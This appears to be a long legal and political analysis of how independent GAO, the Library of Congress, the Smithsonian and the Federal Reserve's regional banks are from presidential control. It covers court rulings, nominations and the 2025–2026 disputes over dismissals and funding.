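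White dissented again, arguing that state law had created the board and that both Congress and the executive branch had defended it. Stevens thought the board's formal origin mattered less than Congress's role in insisting on it, defining its powers in detail and controlling who could sit on it. If formal origin were decisive, he warned, Congress could attach a similar board to almost any state program that received federal money. The ruling prevents Congress from keeping control of a public project by giving a committee of its members a veto, even if another government formally creates the project.

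The airport authority had to choose the board's members from lists that congressional leaders supplied. Stevens's opinion contrasted this with the selection of the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, for which a commission only "recommends" candidates. A President could cite that contrast to argue that the commission's list is not binding, including for the vacancy that opened when Gene Dodaro's term ended in December 2025.

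### The powers GAO kept

Neither ruling took away GAO's existing powers. It may still do the following:

- **Audit.** GAO examines how agencies spend money and how well their programs work, either at the request of Congress or on the Comptroller General's own initiative.
- **Demand records.** Audits depend on agencies handing over their files, and they do not always do so.
- **Issue legal opinions.** GAO tells Congress whether it thinks an agency has spent or withheld money lawfully.
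- **Decide bid protests.** A company that thinks an agency broke the rules in awarding a contract can complain to GAO, which recommends a remedy. The agency makes the final decision.
- **Sue over withheld funds.** The Comptroller General may ask a court to make the executive branch release money that Congress has appropriated.

The executive branch can frustrate much of this by not cooperating. Matthew Lawrence, a law professor at Emory University, reports in *Is the GAO the Next Battlefield* (2026) that the first Trump administration repeatedly refused GAO's investigative requests and told agencies to ignore its legal opinions. He still considers the opinions valuable because they help Congress, the courts and the public understand whether complicated spending decisions are legal. GAO has also raised legal problems with Democratic presidents' actions, including Barack Obama's health insurance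 payments and Joe Biden's student loan forgiveness.

Some of GAO's powers may go beyond informing Congress. Blackmun pointed out that Burger's definition of execution seemed to cover duties the office had held since 1921, such as ruling conclusively on whether an agency may lawfully make a payment. The power to sue is the most open to legal challenge, because *Buckley* treated lawsuits to enforce the law as the executive's job.

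Impoundment is a President's refusal to spend money that Congress has appropriated. Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, a President who wants to cancel spending must ask Congress to agree and may withhold the money for 45 days while it considers the request. If Congress does not pass a bill in that time, the President must release the money, and the Comptroller General can sue if the President does not.

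*Bowsher* did not settle whether GAO's power to sue is constitutional. Burger listed the power among the Comptroller General's other duties but did not rule on it, and Stevens wrote that his reasoning need not disturb existing duties that do not bind the nation. GAO could argue that suing to protect Congress's control of spending is different from suing to enforce a law against a private citizen. A President could reply that an agent of Congress may not sue to enforce any law.

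Lawrence thinks GAO should be using its power to sue. He reads a recent Supreme Court emergency ruling as suggesting that in certain cases nobody else may sue. If he is right and the Comptroller General does not sue, an unlawful impoundment could go unchallenged in court. But a suit would risk a ruling that GAO cannot sue at all.

### What a finding achieved in September 2026

On 25 September 2026, five days before the fiscal year ended, President Trump told Congress that he meant to cancel about $810 million in spending from 11 accounts, including money for immigrant services and diversity programs. The House was out of session until after the November election, so Congress had almost no chance to respond before the money expired (Freking, 2026, *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending*, Associated Press). A cancellation timed this way is called a pocket rescission.

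GAO answered the following Tuesday in *Impoundment Control Act of 1974* (2026), a legal opinion on the President's message. Its general counsel wrote that withholding any amount of money past its expiry date undermines Congress's constitutional power over spending. The administration had to make the money available unless Congress passed a bill agreeing to the cuts. Roll Call's *Trump’s funding cancellation violates budget law, GAO says* (2026) reported that the opinion reaffirmed GAO's earlier view that pocket rescissions are illegal.

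GAO had no authority to order the release of the money, but it gave Congress a clear legal judgment within four days, while the money was still available. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, said many of his colleagues agreed with some of the cuts, but he expected argument and probably lawsuits over how Trump had made them. Democrats were working on stricter wording for the next spending bills.

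Thune expected the courts to make the final decision, and their most recent ruling had favored the President. In 2025 Trump used a pocket rescission, the first in nearly 50 years, to block $4.9 billion in foreign aid. The Supreme Court declined to stop him, relying heavily on his authority over foreign affairs. That reasoning would help him less with domestic spending, but a court would first have to decide whether anyone other than GAO could bring the case.

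## Can a President take control of an agency of Congress?

A President who cannot give orders to an agency of Congress can still try to choose the person who runs it. President Trump has tried this at two such agencies since 2025. At GAO, he waited for the Comptroller General's term to end and then nominated an official from his budget office. At the Library of Congress, he fired the Librarian before the term ended and named a Justice Department official to fill in.

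### Ten months without a nominee at GAO

Gene Dodaro's term as Comptroller General ended on 29 December 2025. By then GAO and the White House budget office were openly hostile to each other. Russell Vought, the budget director, had argued that GAO should not exist. Dodaro replied that Vought "does not value transparency and accountability", according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate and Trump on a collision course*.

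Orice Williams Brown, a senior GAO official, became acting head. The President had no part in choosing her. The law lets a Comptroller General designate someone inside GAO to fill in during a vacancy, and the Federal Vacancies Reform Act, which lets Presidents fill many senior posts temporarily, excludes GAO by name. Dodaro also started as acting head, picked by his predecessor, David Walker, who resigned in 2008. Dodaro ran the office for more than two years before Barack Obama nominated him.

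The commission of congressional leaders that is supposed to recommend at least three candidates for Comptroller General had still not done so when Democrats won control of the Senate in the November 2026 elections. Republicans, who would keep their majority only until January, began to hurry. Roll Call reporter Paul Krawzak wrote in *Bipartisan process for picking GAO chief breaks down* (2026) that, according to Democratic aides, Republican staff on the Senate committee that handles the nomination contacted some Democratic offices on a Wednesday afternoon and asked for names by 8 o'clock the next morning. That Thursday the committee's chairman, Rand Paul, announced a hearing on a nominee without saying who it was.

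Paul said that Democrats had known about the vacancy "for months and months and months" and could simply send in a list. He also pointed out that the two parties had submitted separate lists the last time. He was right about that, and the commission's record is weaker than its defenders suggest. It has completed its work three times since Congress created it in 1980, and agreed on a list only once:

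- In 1981 it voted to recommend eight people, and Ronald Reagan chose Charles Bowsher from among them.
- After Bowsher's term ended in 1996, the members interviewed candidates for months and could not agree. Each party sent Bill Clinton a list, and Clinton had one of his own. David Walker was on all three. The Senate confirmed him more than two years after Bowsher left.
- Between 2008 and 2010 the commission interviewed about 20 people and split again, so Obama also received two lists.

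But in each of those rounds the commission met, took applications and questioned candidates before the President chose anyone. Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, noted that all three nominees had support from both parties. In 2026 the White House named its candidate before Congress had sent it a list. Walker, who went through the process, told Krawzak that bypassing it would damage the credibility of whoever got the job.

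Opponents would have trouble challenging the nomination in court on this ground, because the commission only recommends names. A law that bound the President to the commission's list might be unconstitutional, since the Constitution gives the President the power to nominate officers. The practical remedy is for the Senate to refuse its consent.

### The argument over Eric Ueland

On 16 November Trump nominated Eric Ueland, the budget office's deputy director for management, to head GAO. Krawzak, in *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO* (2026), called the choice of a top official of that office unprecedented, but there was one earlier case: in 1966 Lyndon Johnson made Elmer Staats Comptroller General when Staats was deputy director of the same office, then called the Bureau of the Budget. GAO, which has about 3,000 employees, has repeatedly found that the budget office broke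 the law in handling federal money.

Ueland has spent much of his career working in Congress, first as chief of staff to Senate majority leader Bill Frist and later as head of the Senate Budget Committee's Republican staff for four years. At his hearing on 19 November, he promised to oversee the administration he had helped to run. "I'm not here as a plant," he said, and he told senators he had barely discussed the job with Vought, as Heckman and Newhouse reported in *'I'm not here as a plant.'* (2026). Democrats on the committee questioned whether he could lead a nonpartisan office. Republicans on the committee did not, although several other Republican senators had already done so publicly, according to Talking Points Memo's *Senate Dems Slam GOP & GAO Nom* (2026).

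One of those colleagues, John Curtis of Utah, changed his mind within a week. He said Ueland had given him clear commitments to protect GAO's independence, and that he would use his oversight powers to hold Ueland to them. The Senate could do little to enforce such a promise. Once confirmed, Ueland would serve until late 2041, and Congress would find it hard to remove him if he broke his word.

Critics object to more than Ueland's party affiliation. He would judge the legality of spending decisions he had helped supervise, and he would be the only official whom the 1974 budget law authorises to sue the executive branch on Congress's behalf over withheld money. Patty Murray, the senior Democrat on the Appropriations Committee, said it would be "lunacy" to give him the job. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican from North Carolina, made the same argument more mildly. He could not imagine Ueland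 withstanding "the pressure that would come from the people that put him there", he said in Talking Points Memo's *Curtis Is Convinced Vought's Top Deputy Will Uphold GAO's 'Independence'* (2026).

This worry is reasonable even if Ueland is sincere. A Comptroller General could spare the White House without falsifying an audit, because the power to sue and much of the choice of what to investigate are discretionary. Congress would find it hard to prove that a Comptroller General was doing less, and harder to punish it. The long term and difficult removal procedure are meant to protect a Comptroller General who offends people in power, but they would also protect an overly cautious one. They would protect Ueland if he turned against the White House, too, since the President has no statutory power to dismiss him. Some officials do change once they hold a secure post, but if Ueland did not, Congress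 could be left with him for 15 years.

### How one senator stalled the nomination

The committee approved Ueland on 1 December by 8 votes to 7, along party lines. Senate leaders had planned to confirm him in a single vote on a group of nominees, but Tillis refused to let them include him. On 4 December Tillis also refused to let the Senate speed up a separate vote, and called the rushed process a "tactical nuclear weapon" against Senate norms, according to Raw Story's *Trump snubbed again as outgoing GOP senator stalls 'nuclear' rush* (2026), citing Semafor. Republicans then had to decide whether to use some of their few remaining working days to confirm Ueland.

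Tillis's reasons shifted over these weeks. In November he doubted Ueland's independence. By 2 December he was insisting that he objected to how the White House had bypassed Congress, not to Ueland himself, according to Political Wire's *Thom Tillis Confirms He'll Keep Blocking Nominee* (2026). Two days later he called Ueland a "wonderful human being". The procedural complaint may be easier for a Republican to make about a Republican nominee.

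If the Senate does not vote before the new Congress meets in January, the nomination lapses. Maggie Hassan, the Democrat who will then chair the committee, plans to look for a candidate both parties can support. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, has also committed his party to a bipartisan process, as Heckman reported in *Trump's pick to run GAO faces confirmation hurdles in lame-duck Congress* (2026). They cannot make the President nominate such a candidate. If he refuses, Brown or another GAO official can keep running the office.

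GAO's defences have worked so far, but the commission, which Congress designed for this situation, contributed almost nothing. The rule that keeps the President from choosing an acting head protected GAO, as did a shortage of time and Senator Tillis, who would not be running for office again. The Senate might already have confirmed Ueland if it had had a few more weeks or if Tillis had been more compliant.

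### Two dismissals at the Library of Congress

Congress founded the Library of Congress in 1800 as part of the legislative branch. The President appoints the Librarian of Congress, with the Senate's consent, for a ten-year term. The Librarian appoints the Register of Copyrights, who runs the US Copyright Office inside the Library, registers authors' claims and advises Congress on copyright law.

On Thursday, 8 May 2025, Trump fired the Librarian, Carla Hayden. On Friday the Register, Shira Perlmutter, released a report for Congress on whether companies may train generative AI on copyrighted works. She concluded that some of this training was probably lawful "fair use" and some probably required a licence. On Saturday the White House personnel office told her by email that her job was over, "effective immediately".

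Perlmutter alleges that the President fired her because he disagreed with the report. The timing fits, and she cites his later statements as part of her evidence. But he had dismissed Hayden the day before the report came out, so he may already have meant to replace the Library's leadership.

The President then named Todd Blanche, the deputy attorney general, as acting Librarian. Blanche named another Justice Department official, Paul Perkins, as acting Register. The Library's staff accepted neither. Robert Newlen, who had worked there for more than forty years, took over as acting Librarian under the Library's own rules, and Perlmutter kept working. It probably helped that the Library stands beside the Capitol and that the Capitol Police, who guard it, answer to Congress. At the US Institute of Peace two months earlier, the administration's staff had entered the building with police help.

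### Why the appeals court kept Perlmutter in office

Perlmutter sued, arguing that only the Librarian could dismiss her and that Blanche was not the Librarian. She could make this argument without showing that the President had been wrong to fire Hayden.

The trial judge refused to protect her job while the case went on. He reasoned that losing a post for some months is not usually the kind of irreparable harm that justifies an emergency order. He relied on *Trump v. Wilcox* (2025), an emergency order in which the Supreme Court said that letting a dismissed official keep using executive power harms the government more than being kept out of office harms the official.

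On 10 September 2025 a panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reversed that result by two votes to one in *Perlmutter v. Blanche* (2025). It ordered Blanche, Perkins and several White House officials not to interfere with Perlmutter's work during the appeal. Judge Florence Pan wrote an opinion explaining the decision, which Judge J. Michelle Childs joined.

Pan began with the rule that, unless a statute says otherwise, whoever holds the power to appoint also holds the power to dismiss. Congress gave the Librarian alone the power to appoint the Register, so the President's email could not dismiss Perlmutter. The government did not argue otherwise. Its case depended on whether Blanche was lawfully the acting Librarian, because he could then have approved the dismissal afterwards.

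The President had relied on the Vacancies Reform Act for that appointment. The Act covers the heads of an "Executive agency", which means an executive department, a government corporation or an independent establishment in the executive branch. Pan found that the Library was probably none of these. It is neither on the statutory list of departments nor a corporation. More than a dozen provisions in the same part of the US Code mention the Library of Congress separately from executive agencies, which would make no sense if it were one.

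As a fallback, the government argued that the President's constitutional duty to see that the laws are carried out allowed him to name any acting Librarian he liked. Pan rejected this by citing Judge Gregory Katsas, a Trump appointee, who in a different dispute had thought it unlikely that this duty lets a President install an acting head without a Senate vote or a statute authorizing it. If it did, the Senate's consent would be optional for any senior post.

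Pan also explained why *Wilcox* did not settle the matter. She thought this case was different in kind because the President had allegedly punished an official of another branch for her advice to Congress. She added that the Register mainly advises and probably does not hold substantial executive power.

Judge Justin Walker dissented. In his view, the Register does use executive power, and the Supreme Court had already told lower courts in such cases to leave the dismissed official out of office until the lawsuit ends. He saw no reason to treat Perlmutter differently from the commissioners and board members whose reinstatement the justices had blocked earlier that year.

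### Is the Library really part of the executive branch?

The administration took Walker's point further when it asked the Supreme Court to lift the order. It argued that the Library is an executive department whatever Congress calls it, because the Librarian and the Register issue binding rules, decide cases and take part in international copyright negotiations.

There is good authority for this. Every three years the Librarian decides which people may lawfully break the digital locks on films, software and other works. The Librarian also appoints the Copyright Royalty Judges, who set the fees that some businesses must pay to use music. The Constitution allows only the President, the courts and the heads of departments to appoint inferior officers, so a challenger argued that the royalty judges held their posts unlawfully. The same appeals court ruled in 2012 that the Librarian is the head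 of a department, and that the Library in this role is "undoubtedly" part of the executive branch. Congress needed that ruling to save its royalty system, but it now makes it harder to argue that the President cannot control the Library.

*Slaughter* strengthens the argument, because the Copyright Office carries out a law against private parties whenever it refuses to register a claim. Pan's view that the Register holds little executive power is therefore the weakest part of her opinion.

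Her reading of the Vacancies Reform Act is much harder to attack. A body can use executive power, as the Constitution defines it, and still fall outside a statute that Congress wrote for a narrower group of agencies. Even if the Library belongs entirely to the executive branch, the President needs a law that lets him choose its temporary head. He could avoid the problem by nominating a Librarian in the ordinary way, who could dismiss Perlmutter as soon as the Senate had confirmed the appointment.

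The Supreme Court waited to rule on the government's request until it had decided *Slaughter* and *Cook*. On 30 June 2026, the day after those rulings, it refused to remove Perlmutter during the appeal. In a two-sentence order, the Court said this was "not a ruling on the merits", according to Roll Call's *Supreme Court says Library of Congress official can stay in job*. It left open whether a President can remove officials inside the Library. The justices may have doubted Blanche's appointment, or they may only have thought that keeping Perlmutter in office for another few months would not greatly harm the government.

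The administration has since returned to the appeals court. It now argues that the *Cook* decision protected a Federal Reserve governor and gives Perlmutter no right to stay in office while her case continues, according to Law360's *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal*.

### Could a court call GAO an executive agency too?

A lawsuit now makes a similar claim about GAO, and federal statutes give it some support. The definition of "independent establishment" that Pan used for the Library has a separate clause that expressly includes GAO, which makes GAO an "Executive agency" for many personnel laws. The Vacancies Reform Act therefore had to exclude GAO by name. The President also appoints GAO's head, and GAO took over some of its duties from a Treasury official in 1921.

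Stronger evidence places GAO in the legislative branch. Congress declared in 1945 that GAO is part of that branch, and *Bowsher* depended on treating the Comptroller General as an official under Congress's control. A definition in a personnel law mainly determines which employment rules apply, and it would be a poor reason to set that evidence aside. If a court accepted the claim, however, the President would have a strong argument under *Slaughter* for dismissing the Comptroller General at will, despite the 15-year term.

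The administration has taken the opposite position on GAO. Krawzak reported that it dismisses GAO's legal opinions on the ground that a legislative agency has no authority over the executive branch. The administration could defend both positions by saying that GAO only gives advice, while the Library makes rules. But this still puts agencies of Congress in a difficult position, because the executive may ignore those that have no power over outsiders and may claim control of those that do.

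### Who should appoint the heads of Congress's agencies?

GAO and the Library of Congress both belong to Congress, but the President appoints their heads, which makes them vulnerable to presidential control. The Library is more exposed because Congress never restricted the President's power to dismiss the Librarian. At GAO, the President has to wait for a vacancy, which normally comes once every 15 years.

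One proposed repair is for Congress to make these appointments itself, as it already does for two other posts.

| Post | Who appoints | Who can dismiss | Main power beyond informing Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comptroller General | President, with the Senate's consent | Congress, by impeachment or joint resolution | Suing over withheld funds |
| Librarian of Congress | President, with the Senate's consent | President | Making binding copyright rules |
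| Architect of the Capitol, since 2023 | A commission of congressional leaders | The same commission | Running the Capitol's buildings and grounds |
| Director of the Congressional Budget Office | Leaders of the House and Senate | Either chamber | None |

The Architect of the Capitol maintains the buildings where Congress works. Until 2023 the President chose the Architect from names suggested by a commission of lawmakers, much as at GAO. Then an inspector general accused the Architect, Brett Blanton, of misusing an official car, among other things. Leaders of both parties wanted him gone, but short of impeaching him they had to ask President Biden to fire him. Later that year Congress used the annual defence bill to give a commission of its own members the power to appoint and dismiss the Architect. A President would find it hard to veto such a large bill over this one change.

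GAO and the Library would lose more from the same change. *Buckley* bars people chosen by Congress from enforcing the law, so a Comptroller General appointed by Congress could still audit and issue legal opinions but would almost certainly lose the power to sue. GAO has used that power only once, in 1975, but losing it would matter more if the courts decide that nobody else may challenge an unlawful impoundment.

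Congress would first have to move the copyright powers out of the Library. The Legislative Branch Agencies Clarification Act, which the House passed by voice vote in June 2026, would end the Library's supervision of the Copyright Office and have the President appoint the Register with the Senate's consent. Joe Mullin objected in Techdirt that this would make an already influential office more political and weaken the few checks on it. He has a point about the Register's advice, because a President who disliked a report like Perlmutter's could fire its author directly under the bill. Congress could avoid this by dividing the office, so that a presidential appointee registered copyrights and made the rules while the experts who advise Congress stayed in the Library.

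Appointment by Congress would also make these agencies more dependent on whichever party controls Congress. In 1995 a new Republican majority closed the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised Congress on science for more than twenty years, by ending its funding. A commission with equal numbers from each party would make it harder to install a loyalist, but its members might not agree on anyone. GAO's commission failed to agree in two of its three completed rounds. The law would then need to specify who runs the agency until someone is appointed, and to prevent the President from making that choice, as the GAO statute does.

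## How independent is the Smithsonian?

The Smithsonian Institution runs most of the national museums in Washington, several research centres and the National Zoo. Its head is chosen by a board, and the President appoints none of the board's members. The President does appoint the heads of GAO and the Library of Congress. When President Trump set out in 2025 to change how the Smithsonian's museums present American history, he could not begin by appointing his own head of the institution.

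### A bequest with conditions

James Smithson, an English scientist, left all his property to the United States to found "an Establishment for the increase ...". Congress accepted the gift in 1836 and then argued for ten years about how to use it. An 1846 Act created the Institution, put a Board of Regents in charge of it, and kept the money in the Treasury. The United States holds legal title to the property as a trustee and must use it for Smithson's purpose.

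Congress seems to have meant to keep the President from controlling the Smithsonian. In *Office of Government Ethics Jurisdiction Over the Smithsonian Institution* (2008), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on law, John Elwood found that Congress had probably acted as the local legislature for the District of Columbia when it created the institution. Many people at the time doubted that the executive had any constitutional authority to run a charity.

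The board has seventeen seats:

- the Chief Justice and the Vice President, who sit because of their offices;
- three senators and three members of the House;
- nine citizens, whom Congress appoints by joint resolution for six-year terms.

The Regents choose the Secretary, who manages the Institution and supervises the museum directors. Under the 1846 Act, they can remove the Secretary whenever they think the Institution's interests require it. The Secretary therefore depends entirely on the board to keep the job, and has less job security on paper than an FTC commissioner used to have. Elwood concluded that the President cannot remove a Regent, but that Congress presumably can remove those it appoints. Congress did so in 1863, when it replaced a Regent for giving "aid and comfort" to the Confederacy.

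The President has one formal way to influence the board. Congress appoints citizen Regents by joint resolution, which needs his signature, so he could veto a candidate he disliked. The seat would then stay empty unless two-thirds of each chamber overrode him. He would still need Congress to appoint anyone he wanted.

The trust protects the Smithsonian's independence less than the board does. Smithson's purpose is so broad that both sides in an argument over an exhibition can claim to serve it. It is also unclear who could sue if the Regents neglected that purpose. An attorney general usually enforces a charitable trust for the public, but the US Attorney General works for the President.

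### Federal for some laws and private for others

Margaret Dong worked at the Hirshhorn, the Smithsonian's museum of modern art, and sometimes travelled with paintings it lent out. In 1993 she took annual leave and accompanied a Miró from Barcelona to New York without asking permission. Her supervisors heard rumours and telephoned colleagues in New York before they spoke to her, then suspended her for five days. The Privacy Act requires a federal agency, whenever practicable, to get information that could count against someone from that person. Dong sued, and a trial court awarded her $2,500.

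In *Dong v. Smithsonian Institution* (1997), the D.C. Circuit ruled against Dong because the Smithsonian was not an "agency" under the Privacy Act. Judge Stephen Williams found it clear that the Smithsonian was outside the executive branch. Congress or its members controlled fifteen of the seventeen seats on its Board of Regents, and he saw no evidence that the Secretary answered to the President. Dong argued that the Smithsonian was still an "authority" of the government. Its federal charter, federal money and representation in court by the Justice Department, including in her case, supported that argument. Williams answered that an authority must have some governmental power. The Smithsonian makes no binding rules for the public and decides nobody's legal rights, and though it has its own police on its grounds, private museums also have guards.

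Under other laws the same institution counts as federal, because Congress used different words or had a different aim.

| Law | Does the Smithsonian count as federal? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Tort Claims Act, on suits for injuries | Yes | The Act covers "independent establishments" |
| Federal property law | Yes, as an "executive agency" | The law replaced an older one that named the Smithsonian |
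| Inspector General Act | Yes | Congress listed it by name |
| State insurance rules | Yes, so it is immune | Federal officials and Congress dominate its governance and funding |
| Privacy Act | No | It has no power over the public |
| Executive-branch ethics programme | No | It is outside the executive branch |

In the Justice Department's *The Status of the Smithsonian Institution* (1988), Douglas Kmiec advised the government to decide statute by statute whether the Smithsonian counts as an executive agency. He called it one "solely for the purposes" of the federal property law. The Smithsonian's lawyers have taken whichever side suited them. In 1987 they told Kmiec's office that it was a charitable trust separate from all three branches, but they called it a federal instrumentality in the 1990s, when states wanted it to register as a charity.

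The Constitution still applies to the Smithsonian even though it is called a trust. In the Office of Legal Counsel's *Immunity of Smithsonian Institution from State Insurance Laws* (1997), Randolph Moss applied the test that the Supreme Court had used for Amtrak. Congress created the Smithsonian by a special law, and every Regent holds a seat through a federal office or an appointment by Congress. Moss concluded that the Smithsonian was part of the government for the purpose of immunity from state law.

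*Slaughter* probably does not allow the President to dismiss the Secretary. Anne Joseph O'Connell, a Stanford law professor, argued in *How the Smithsonian Could Fall* (The Atlantic, 2026) that the ruling covers people who use executive power and that the Smithsonian's work is very different from the FTC's. Her view fits *Dong*. A President's lawyers could reply that spending public money under a statute also counts as carrying out the law, as *Bowsher* suggests. But they would have to abandon the Justice Department's 2008 opinion, and the White House has already conceded much of the point. Its own review accepted that the Smithsonian "is organizationally separate from the executive branch", according to *The White House Campaign to Seize Control of the Smithsonian* (2026), a partisan report by the Committee on House Administration Democrats that quotes the review.

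### Going through the Vice President

Trump's first order on the subject, the White House's *Restoring Truth and Sanity to American History* (2025), signed on 27 March, shows how little direct power he had over the Smithsonian. He told the Secretary of the Interior to find and reverse changes at parks and monuments that he considered partisan, but for the Smithsonian he had to use intermediaries. Vice President JD Vance was to work "through his role" on its board to remove "improper ideology", and to ask congressional leaders for citizen Regents who supported the policy. Vance and the White House budget director were also to ask Congress to forbid spending on exhibits that "degrade shared American values".

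At the end of May, Trump announced on social media that he had fired Kim Sajet, the director of the National Portrait Gallery, for being "highly partisan" and supporting diversity programmes. He gave no legal basis, and Sajet kept coming to work, according to NPR's *President Trump said he fired a Smithsonian museum director* (2025).

The Regents met on 9 June. Michigan Public (2025) reported that their statement did not mention Sajet, but said that the Secretary made all personnel decisions with the board's oversight and that the board supported the Secretary, Lonnie Bunch. The Regents also made some concessions, telling Bunch to set expectations for unbiased content, give directors time to make changes, and report back on whether any staff should go. Sajet resigned four days later.

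The board had protected the rule that the President cannot dismiss a museum director. The director he wanted gone still resigned within two weeks, although resignation lets a director leave on her own terms and her superior choose the replacement.

### The exhibition review and the signs on the pavement

In August 2025 the White House wrote to Bunch that it would review exhibitions at eight museums, with others to follow. The review would include "on-site observational visits", according to the letter quoted in *White House reviewing Smithsonian exhibits* (NBC News). The President had no power to order changes, but a review could make curators cautious. In December, White House officials complained that the Smithsonian had not handed over enough material and suggested that its funding depended on compliance with the March order.

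The effect of the pressure is difficult to measure. According to a video caption published with *Trump orders warnings signs be put in front of Smithsonian* (Hallas, 2026), the National Portrait Gallery removed a mention of Trump's two impeachments from a plaque. The caption gives no reason for the change, and museums rewrite labels for many reasons. Shanita Brackett became acting director of the National Museum of African American History and Culture, which Trump's first order had criticised by name, in March 2025. She has said "We have not changed any exhibitions", according to Inquisitr's *Smithsonian names Shanita Brackett director of African American history museum* (2026). A director has good reason to deny being pressured. Visitors can check whether an exhibition is still there, but they cannot see the exhibitions that curators decided not to propose.

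On 4 July 2026 the White House published its findings on the National Museum of American History, accusing the Smithsonian's leaders of "extreme political activism". Bunch told his staff that there was always room for improvement but that the report was "not a fair characterization", according to *Outgoing Secretary Lonnie Bunch affirms Smithsonian's commitment to telling 'full' American story* (ABC News, 2026). The House Democrats' report noted that the White House's 162-page report made no recommendations apart from a warning sign for the museum's entrances.

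Three weeks later, in an executive order published in July (Federal Register, 2026), Trump told the National Park Service to put up temporary signs telling visitors that the exhibits should be renovated and where to find accurate history. The signs were to go on the pavements outside the museum, which Trump controlled because the Park Service maintains them. According to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026), he chose this site because he lacked the authority to fire the Smithsonian's leaders quickly or to change the exhibits.

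Congress established the Kennedy Center, Washington's main centre for the performing arts, as a bureau of the Smithsonian, but it has its own board, and the President appoints most of the trustees. In February 2025 Trump replaced trustees he disliked, and the new board made him chairman. PBS contrasted the two institutions when it explained why he could not move as fast at the Smithsonian's museums. Both had federal money and a cultural mission, so the difference is most likely due to who appoints the board.

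### How much of the money is federal?

In the July order, Trump also told four officials, among them the budget director, to use every available authority over the Smithsonian, including "funding or contract conditions". This could matter more than the signs. In September the Interior Department threatened that federal agencies would stop cooperating on exhibits and funding them if the museums did not change.

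The Smithsonian would find it hard to do without federal support. In 1977 an appeals court put the federal share of its operating funds at about 75 percent. The Smithsonian more recently put the share at about 62 percent, including federal grants and contracts. Congress now appropriates more than $1 billion a year for it. Dong's lawyers estimated in the 1990s that about 70 percent of the staff were federal civil servants. Donations, investments and shops supply most of the Smithsonian's other income, which could keep some programmes going but could not support the museums at their present size.

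A President cannot lawfully withhold the Smithsonian's appropriation just because he dislikes an exhibition, as House Democrats argued, citing a 1975 Supreme Court ruling on spending that Congress had ordered. This limit is hard to enforce, because the Government Accountability Office hardly ever sues and the Smithsonian usually relies on Justice Department lawyers, who are unlikely to sue the President on its behalf. Congress, however, could lawfully attach conditions to the money, and the board gives no protection against a President whose party in Congress is willing to do that.

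### Who follows Lonnie Bunch?

On 8 September 2026 Bunch announced that he would retire in December, after 38 years with the Smithsonian and seven as Secretary. The pressure may have driven him out, but after such a long career he might have been leaving anyway. SEJ's *Smithsonian Leadership Changes Give Trump An Opening For Control* (2026), a news digest, described the succession as the President's biggest opportunity yet to influence the institution.

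The Regents will choose the next Secretary, and Vice President Vance has one vote. Two of the seventeen seats were empty in September, according to a Washington Post passage that JamesWNeal (2026) posted on Mastodon. If all fifteen remaining Regents voted, Vance would need seven others to agree with him, and the members of Congress on the board come from both parties. JamesWNeal's comment that the President in effect chooses the Secretary is therefore an overstatement. But the Regents also have to think about next year's appropriation, and they could freely elect someone mainly because the White House would not object.

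Bunch was still filling senior posts in his last weeks as Secretary. NPR's *Under scrutiny, Smithsonian announces new director of African American museum* (2026) reports that on 3 December the Smithsonian made Brackett's appointment as the museum's director permanent, effective 14 December. Bunch, the museum's founding director, said continuity of leadership was important to its future. The President still had no power to replace Brackett, although the next Secretary could.

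### Why a regulator could not copy this board

The board has kept the President from taking direct control of the Smithsonian, and it can lawfully do so because a museum does not regulate anyone. In *Dong*, Williams warned that if the Smithsonian had executive powers, the way Congress appoints its Regents would appear unconstitutional. Elwood added that the Constitution bars members of Congress from holding federal office, which would rule out the six on the board.

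A body that licensed or fined companies would therefore need a board that Congress did not appoint, and after *Slaughter* the President could probably dismiss its leaders at will. Congress could put a research institute or a public collection under a board like the Smithsonian's with much less legal risk, but it would still have to decide who would pay for the work.

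## What protects the Federal Reserve's regional banks?

The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, pays its costs from its own income, mostly interest on the government bonds it owns, so it does not need funding from Congress. Private commercial banks hold the stock of its twelve regional Reserve Banks. Five of the twelve votes that set US interest rates are cast by heads of the Reserve Banks, whom the President does not appoint.

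The Reserve Banks' independence depends on the Board of Governors, the federal agency in Washington that supervises them. The President can dismiss the Board's members only for cause, and the Supreme Court allows that limit because of the history of American central banking. Private ownership of the Reserve Banks' stock gives them little protection.

### Who owns a Reserve Bank and who runs it

Congress created the Reserve Banks in 1913 and required every nationally chartered bank to buy stock in its district's Reserve Bank. State-chartered banks may join too. The stock carries few of the rights of ordinary shares and is closer to a membership deposit. A member bank cannot sell it or pledge it for a loan, and has one vote in an election for directors however many shares it holds. The law caps the dividend at 6 percent a year, and large banks receive less when Treasury yields are below that.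 The Treasury gets most of the remaining profit.

Each Reserve Bank has nine directors, in three classes.

| Class | Who chooses the three directors | Who may serve | Do they help choose the bank's president? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Member banks | Representatives of the member banks | No |
| B | Member banks | People who do not work for a bank | Yes |
| C | Board of Governors | People who neither work for a bank nor own bank stock | Yes |

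Class A directors also voted on the bank's president until 2010, when Congress took that vote away after the financial crisis. The directors run a real search. When William Dudley announced in November 2017 that he would retire as president of the New York Fed, its board formed a committee that could invite comments from the district and hire search firms, according to *Insider Interest, Not Industry Influence* (Hayes 2019). The Board of Governors must approve the directors' choice, and the president serves a five-year term.

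The Federal Open Market Committee sets a target for the interest rate at which banks lend to each other overnight. Its members are the seven governors, the president of the New York Fed and four other regional bank presidents, who rotate each year. The committee orders the New York Fed to buy or sell government securities until the rate reaches the target. Buying securities puts cash into the banks and tends to lower the rate, and selling them does the opposite.

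### What the Board can do to a Reserve Bank

The President appoints the Board's seven governors, with the Senate's consent, to staggered 14-year terms. Their powers over the Reserve Banks are very broad. Justice Clarence Thomas listed many of them in his dissent in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the case on whether President Trump could fire a governor. Under the 1913 Act, the Board could charge the Reserve Banks for its expenses, write rules for their directors, suspend or remove their officers, and reorganise or close a Reserve Bank.

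The Board must give a dismissed bank president its reasons in writing, but it may not need good cause. In the Office of Legal Counsel's *Appointment and Removal of Federal Reserve Bank Members* (2019), Henry Whitaker concluded that the Board can dismiss bank presidents at will. He was reviewing a bill that would have given all twelve presidents a permanent vote on interest rates, and he had to explain why any of them could vote on rates at all.

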